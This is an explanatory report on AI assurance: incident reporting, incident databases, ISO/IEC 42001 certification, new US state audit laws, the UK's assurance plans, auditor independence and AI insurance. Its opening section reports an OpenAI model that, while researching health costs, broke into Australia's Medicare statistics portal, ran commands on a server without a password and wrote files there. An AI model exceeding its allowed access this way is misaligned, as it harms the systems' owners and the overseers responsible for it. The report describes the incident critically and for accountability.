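On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public health care in Australia broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI noticed the activity in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, it emailed a public inbox at the responsible agency, which staff checked once a day. The agency alerted Australia's cyber security service on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

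About 58 of the 84 days before the email passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, and it spent the other 26 or so investigating. A 72-hour deadline would have removed most of the time spent investigating. Such deadlines start only when a company knows what happened, so only better monitoring could have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner.

The direct damage appears small. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that neither side found evidence of access to personal records. OpenAI says the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September.

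The model had found a way to make the server run commands without a password. Until someone told the agency, it had no reason to look for this weakness, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Evidence also disappears with time, since an organisation that keeps server logs for 60 days would have deleted those from June before the email arrived. The delay damaged trust as well. Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

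OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A company has some reason to wait, since a first report may be wrong and cause needless alarm. A short notice that separates what the company knows from what it is still checking avoids most of this problem. The bank should require its vendor to send such a notice within a fixed number of hours to a named contact who can be reached at night. It should also test that contact once a year, because the Australian agency took another 12 days to ask its first question.

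### What incident databases can show

The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports about harm or near-harm from AI (Booth, 2026, in TIME). It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures quoted by the security company RockCyber. The OECD runs a separate monitor that draws on news articles and lists about 19,565 incidents and hazards. The totals differ so much partly because the OECD also counts hazards, which are events that could have led to harm.

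New database entries do not always describe new incidents. The AI Incident Database added 108 entries from November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026) and 148 from May to July. The later roundup (Atherton, 2026) explains that some entries concern older events, and that editors sometimes collect many cases on one subject, such as a group of reports from Kosovo. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database also revises its figures for past years.

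Calculating a failure rate requires a measure of use as well as a complete count of incidents. If complaints about the bank's chatbot rise from 40 to 60 a month while its answers rise from 200,000 to 400,000, the complaint rate falls from 20 to 15 per 100,000 answers. Nobody has a comparable total for all uses of AI, so the 55% rise in recorded incidents from 2024 to 2025 is compatible with AI becoming more dangerous, safer or just more common. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the amount of news about AI is a poor measure of how much people use it.

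News reports also favour dramatic failures, so a customer who loses €3 to a wrong answer will hardly ever appear in a database. The entries can still provide test cases. Before letting the chatbot issue refunds, the bank could read every entry about customer-service agents and check whether its own limits would have stopped each failure.

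## Independent audits, certification and insurance

Regulators, customers and insurers often want an outsider to check a company's evidence about its AI systems, but they also need a reason to trust the outsider.

### Who checks the checkers

Older fields, such as food safety and information security, oversee auditors through a chain of checks. The auditor usually works for a certification body, which reads the audit report and decides whether to issue a certificate. An accreditation body checks the certification body. The UK's national accreditation body is UKAS.

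The chain lets a buyer rely on a certifier it has never heard of, as long as the certificate carries the accreditor's mark. A firm can also issue certificates without accreditation, and these may look just as official, so if the bank's vendor presents a certificate, the bank should look up the certifier in the accreditor's public register.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is the main international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, and it applies to companies that use AI as well as those that build it. To qualify for a certificate, the bank would have to:

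1. decide which departments and AI systems the management system covers;
2. adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and train staff;
3. assess the risks, including the effects on people, and choose measures against them (an annex lists 38 possible controls, and the bank must justify leaving any out);
4. run its AI systems under these measures, keep records and compare the results with its own targets;
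5. audit itself, report to senior management and correct the problems it finds.

The certifier's auditors first read the bank's documents to see whether it is ready for a full audit. They then interview staff and check a sample of records to see whether the bank does what the documents describe. Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year.

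ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifiers. It builds on a general standard for management system certifiers, which bars them from advising companies on the systems they certify. ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what auditors need to know about AI and how certifiers should calculate audit time. Accreditors can use both standards to assess certifiers.

The certificate covers how the organisation is run, not how accurate any particular system is. If the bank sets a limit of 5% for serious errors in its chatbot's answers about fees, measures 4%, and records the result, an auditor could find that this process works exactly as the standard requires. With 50,000 such questions a month, customers would still get 2,000 seriously wrong answers.

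A certificate is still good evidence on some points, such as whether the bank tests after each update. But the bank chose what the certificate covers, so a reader needs to check that it includes the system in question. A vendor's certificate might cover its recruitment software and leave out its chatbot. The standard also does not give a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act, because that presumption depends on separate harmonised standards.

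### California's two audit laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates the status of "independent verification organisation" for especially expert auditors. AB 1405 requires auditors who do certain work to register with the state.

Both laws use the term "covered AI audit". CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a page with the law's text and earlier drafts, defines it as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI system that are necessary for compliance with state law. An earlier draft referred instead to whether the AI system itself met minimum legal requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final wording is closer to ISO/IEC 42001. Under it, an auditor could confirm that the bank reliably sends job applicants the notices California requires without checking how the ranking tool ranks the applicants.

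Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for verification organisations by 1 January 2028. The agency has to consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. A verification organisation may charge the assessed company a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result.

AB 1405 applies to a wider group. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Registered auditors must:

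- refuse work if a financial, business or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their independence;
- not audit anything they designed, built or operated for the client;
- keep anyone off the audit who had a significant role in its subject at the client in the past twelve months;
- state in the report what they did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access they had;
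- keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

Licensed accountants count as meeting the rules on independence and reports if they follow their profession's standards. The rule on changing jobs is weaker than in an earlier draft, which would have barred auditors from joining a client for a year after the audit. The final law prohibits individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as they finish.

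The registration rule may also cover more people than lawmakers intended. The law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, but the ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person". Read literally, the ban could cover the bank's own internal auditors when they check compliance controls. The rest of the law suggests that the ban is meant for outside firms, and the agency can clarify this in regulations before 2029.

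#### Whether a deployer has to buy an audit

Neither California law requires anyone to buy an audit. SB 813 expressly allows a company to develop, deploy or operate AI in the state without one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The first AI-related draft would have made certification a defence to liability.

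Other laws do require audits, but not of the bank's three systems in California. SB 1119, another new California law, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). An Illinois law signed in July requires major developers of the most advanced models to have yearly independent audits (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). New York City's bias audit law, however, could apply to the ranking tool when the bank recruits there.

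### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

WilmerHale describes California as the third state with an AI audit framework, after Connecticut and Virginia, though Virginia has only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) instruct a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether such a framework is feasible, what it would cost and whether the state should license the auditing organisations.

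Connecticut will run a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 with at most five verification organisations. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) requires each applicant to name the risks it will check, define an acceptable level for each, and propose measures and target values. Each applicant must also have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change, including a change in how or where a company uses it. These requirements come closer than California's law to an assessment of how well a model performs.

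| | California | Connecticut | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Permanent law; criteria due by January 2028, registry by January 2029 | Three-year pilot from July 2027 | Feasibility study |
| What auditors examine | Controls needed to comply with state law; risks, for verification organisations | Whether models meet standards for preventing harm | Undecided |
| Required for deployers | No | No | No |
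| Value in court | Relevant but not conclusive | Admissible only in some private suits | None |

In Connecticut, companies can use verification as evidence only in private suits over personal injury or property damage, and only for risks within the approved scope. They cannot use it in cases brought by the attorney general, or if they acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction. Verification would therefore be of little help to the bank in a dispute over a wrong fee or a refused loan, where the loss is purely financial.

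Connecticut's act would not require the bank to audit its ranking tool either. For AI in employment, the act requires notices but no bias audits or risk assessments, according to FPF's *SB 5 in Five*. Courts may still consider whether an employer tested for bias.

Connecticut has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only eighteen months after it starts. By then the state should know whether companies sign up and what verification costs. It will probably know much less about whether verified models cause fewer injuries, because serious injuries are rare and lawsuits over them take years.

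### The dispute over California's timing

The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), whose members include Workday, Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 813 as premature. In an earlier statement, it said that SB 813 and AB 1405 "put the cart before the horse" (BSA, 2026). BSA argued that the legislature should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification and what an audit should examine. It also objected that the bill sets no minimum experience for verification organisations, requires no recognised accreditation and could depart from international standards.

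Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, argues in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that independent assessments help keep AI safe, that California has to act because the federal government won't, and that the system is voluntary and flexible. The release calls the law the first of its kind in the nation, although Connecticut's governor had approved the pilot there in May.

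New York City required bias audits without first registering auditors, and over half of the published audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained a ratio that should have been impossible. A state that requires audits before deciding who is competent to do them may get the same result.

BSA's objection about lawsuits is stronger. The law gives weight to audits that follow an "identified" standard, but it does not specify who formally identifies one or how. A company is not liable solely because it failed to follow such a standard, but a plaintiff could still ask a jury why the bank never had its chatbot audited when its competitors did. Careful companies could then be expected to have an audit that is officially voluntary.

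BSA would rather rely on impact assessments and risk management programmes. These are useful, but companies write them about themselves. The completed assessments that researchers have examined often leave out the most important harms, an omission that outside audits are meant to catch.

### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK government wants to improve the people who do assurance before it certifies their methods or firms. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to raise quality:

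| Route | What it would recognise | Main drawback the government sees |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's skills and conduct | Needs training and qualifications that barely exist yet |
| Process certification | A method, such as a way of doing a bias audit | Slow, costly and hard to update, and may imply agreement on methods where there is none |
| Accreditation | A firm's competence and impartiality | The services vary too much for general requirements |

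The government chose the first option, with AI auditing as a possible starting point. Its reasons for acting are persuasive. The quality of assurance firms' services is hard to judge, and none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance comes from a UKAS-accredited organisation. The roadmap also cites an estimate that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

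The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has also argued for making AI auditing a profession. This argument is strongest where clients can't judge the work themselves, as in medicine or accountancy. A professional body can require auditors to pass an examination and follow a code of ethics, and can expel those who sign false reports. An auditor who could lose a licence has a reason to refuse when a client asks for a more favourable conclusion. But a licence shows only that an auditor is competent, and a competent auditor with two days and no access to the logs may still miss a serious fault.

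In June 2026, the UK government launched a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for IT. Its tasks for the first year include a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). It is also mapping the information that assurance firms need from their clients, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. Certification of individual auditors would come later.

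The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods and planned to take the first applications in spring 2026. The fund seems to be running late, because the programme for *One year on*, techUK's event on the roadmap's first year, still describes it as opening for applications.

The roadmap also has a commercial aim. It estimates that the UK's assurance market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024 and forecasts £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, which would require growth of about 30% a year. The forecast gives firms a reason to enter the market, but market growth does not in itself improve the quality of audits.

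### A third-party process and its first trial

Kim and colleagues, whose distinction between audits and assurance came up earlier, have designed a process that an outside assessor could follow from start to finish. It has four parts:

- a table that records who is responsible for, consulted on or informed about each stage of the system's life;
- interview questions for each of these people;
- a "maturity matrix", which rates how closely the organisation follows good practice;
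- a template for the final report, modelled on those in accounting.

For the bank's loan assistant, the table might show that nobody is responsible for checking the vendor's updates. The interviews might then reveal that the lending team assumed IT checked them, while IT assumed the vendor did. A test of 300 applications would not find this gap, which could cause errors after the next update.

The researchers tried the process on a system that tags business documents at a large private firm and another that helps a public agency allocate housing resources. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the process is sound and comprehensive, works in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system.

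The trial is good evidence that outsiders can carry out the process and learn something from it. It didn't compare the process with another method, so it can't show that this one finds more problems, and nobody knows how many problems it missed. Six interviews are too few to estimate precisely how many experts would approve of the process. Even if all six had approved without reservation, and the researchers had picked them at random, as many as 39% of experts might still disagree. A convincing test would plant known faults in several systems, send in different teams of assessors and count how many faults each team found.

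### What the reviewer is allowed to see

An auditor's conclusion can be no better than the evidence the company provides. Suppose the chatbot's vendor claims in a published report that its monitoring catches nearly all serious errors within a day, and asks an outside firm to review the claim. The published figures support the claim, but the vendor also shows the firm internal records that it left out of the report, including several cases in which nobody noticed a wrong answer for weeks.

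The firm would have to conclude that the monitoring is weaker than the vendor claims. A reviewer who saw only the published report would have no reason to doubt the claim and might endorse it.

The same problem affects an audit of the bank itself. Each further kind of access lets the auditor rule out more:

| The auditor sees | It can establish | It still can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and summaries | What the bank meant to do | That nobody did it |
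| Test records and staff interviews | Which tests took place and what followed | Bad results that the bank left out |
| The live chatbot, with the auditor's own questions | The error rate on those questions that day | Rare faults, and faults since repaired |
| Customer conversations that the auditor selects | What customers were really told | Faults in the vendor's software that have not yet caused an error |
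| The vendor's instructions and version history | Whether a change explains the errors | Weaknesses inside the underlying model |

An audit depends as much on who selects the answers as on how many the auditor reads. If 500 of the chatbot's 50,000 answers in a month are seriously wrong, an auditor who picks 400 at random should find about four of them, but a chatbot team that picks the 400 itself can easily leave out every wrong one.

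Companies have understandable reasons to limit auditors' access. The UK roadmap mentions commercial secrecy and the fear that sharing too much will make a system less secure. A bank that uses a vendor's system may also lack the right to show an auditor the vendor's instructions, so it should negotiate that right before signing the contract. California's rule that auditors must describe gaps in their access is a sensible minimum. Readers of an audit report should check that description before they read the conclusion.

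### When the audited company pays

Even with full access, an auditor may hesitate to report bad news to a paying client. Suppose the bank pays €60,000 a year for an audit and can choose among ten firms. The firm it hires will probably keep the work if it passes the chatbot, but might lose the client if it fails it. California's ban on fees that depend on the result does not remove this pressure, because the bank can still hire another firm the next year.

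Financial auditing has had the same problem for much longer. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for providing it with other services. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. The United States then barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the board, and created a regulator to inspect audits.

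These reforms have not made financial audits reliably good. The regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, and in 39% in 2024. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a weak audit does not mean the accounts were wrong. Still, financial auditors had these failings despite having licences, detailed standards and a century of practice, and AI auditors have hardly any of these yet.

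Research on bond ratings isolates the effect of payment more clearly. Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang and colleagues (2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did during those years, and that the difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers.

The best experiment on auditor independence comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally hired and paid their own environmental auditors. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then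 polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Smokestack readings are also easier to recheck than an auditor's judgment of a chatbot.

California's laws include neither random assignment nor central payment. Connecticut's pilot puts a different pressure on verifiers, because the state may remove one if a model it verified causes the harm that verification was supposed to prevent and the verifier's methods were to blame. The bank can copy some of the Gujarat design on its own. Its board, rather than the chatbot team, could choose the auditor, sign a three-year contract so that a bad report does not end the work, and pay a second firm to regrade a sample of answers.

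People who call for more auditing may have interests of their own. Fathom's interviews with deployers included the question of who pays for vendors' "independent" validation, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) analysis lists Fathom itself as the bill's source. When Virginia ordered its study, Fathom (2026) welcomed it as the first step any state had taken towards such a framework.

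### Insurance

An insurer has a better reason than an auditor to look for faults, because it pays for the ones it misses. It can also lower premiums for good practice or refuse cover. In principle, insurance could give companies a financial reason to test their AI systems even where no law requires it.

Some insurers have so far responded to generative AI by excluding it from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies, which mainly cover injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies, which applies to claims arising from almost any use of AI. Exclusions from professional liability policies matter more to the bank, because it would normally rely on those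 policies to cover bad advice to customers. A broad exclusion might apply even when an employee made the mistake and used AI only to draft the letter to the customer.

Many older policies don't mention AI. They may cover a chatbot's mistake if they would have covered the same mistake by a person, but the bank won't know for certain until it makes a claim. It should ask its insurer in writing before launch whether such mistakes are covered, and check the wording again at each renewal.

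#### Policies that depend on tests

Other companies sell cover specifically for AI failures. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses how well a system works before insuring it, and the policy pays out if performance later falls below that level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard. The audit includes trying to make the agent fail.

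A policy like Armilla's covers a decline in the system's performance, but it may not cover the mistakes the insurer expected from the start. Suppose the bank's chatbot answers 50,000 questions a month, 95% of them correctly, when the policy begins. The 2,500 wrong answers are expected and might not lead to any payment. If accuracy fell to 85% after an update, there would be 7,500 wrong answers a month, and the bank could claim for the resulting losses. It would need test results from before and after the update to do so, which gives it a strong reason to keep monitoring the chatbot.

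An insurer that designs the test and sells the policy also has less reason to make the test strict if it passes most of the losses on to others.

#### Why AI is hard to price

Insurers set premiums by multiplying how often claims occur by their average cost. They have records of millions of car accidents, but very few of claims over chatbots. Suppose an insurer has covered 1,000 companies for a year and received three claims, averaging €500,000 each. The observed claim rate is 0.3%, but with so few claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.9%. A fair premium, before the insurer's own costs, could then be anywhere from €300 to €4,400 per company.

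More years of data may narrow that range less for AI than they normally would, because the insured system may change several times over those years, making old claims less useful for predicting next year's. Companies also settle many disputes privately, and public incident databases don't record how many systems were in use or what each failure cost.

The losses may also come all at once. Suppose 1,000 banks each have a 1% chance of losing €1 million in a year. If their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and more than twenty would be very unusual. If the banks all rent the same language model and a faulty update affects them all, the insurer still pays €10 million a year on average, but as a single loss of €1 billion once in a hundred years. Few insurers could survive that, so they limit the cover they offer or ask which model each customer uses.

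Insurance can also leave gaps unrelated to AI. Policies often exclude fines, and may exclude money a company owes because of its own promise. If a bank's chatbot promised 50,000 customers a refund of €30 each, the insurer might argue that the €1.5 million is an ordinary debt and refuse to pay.
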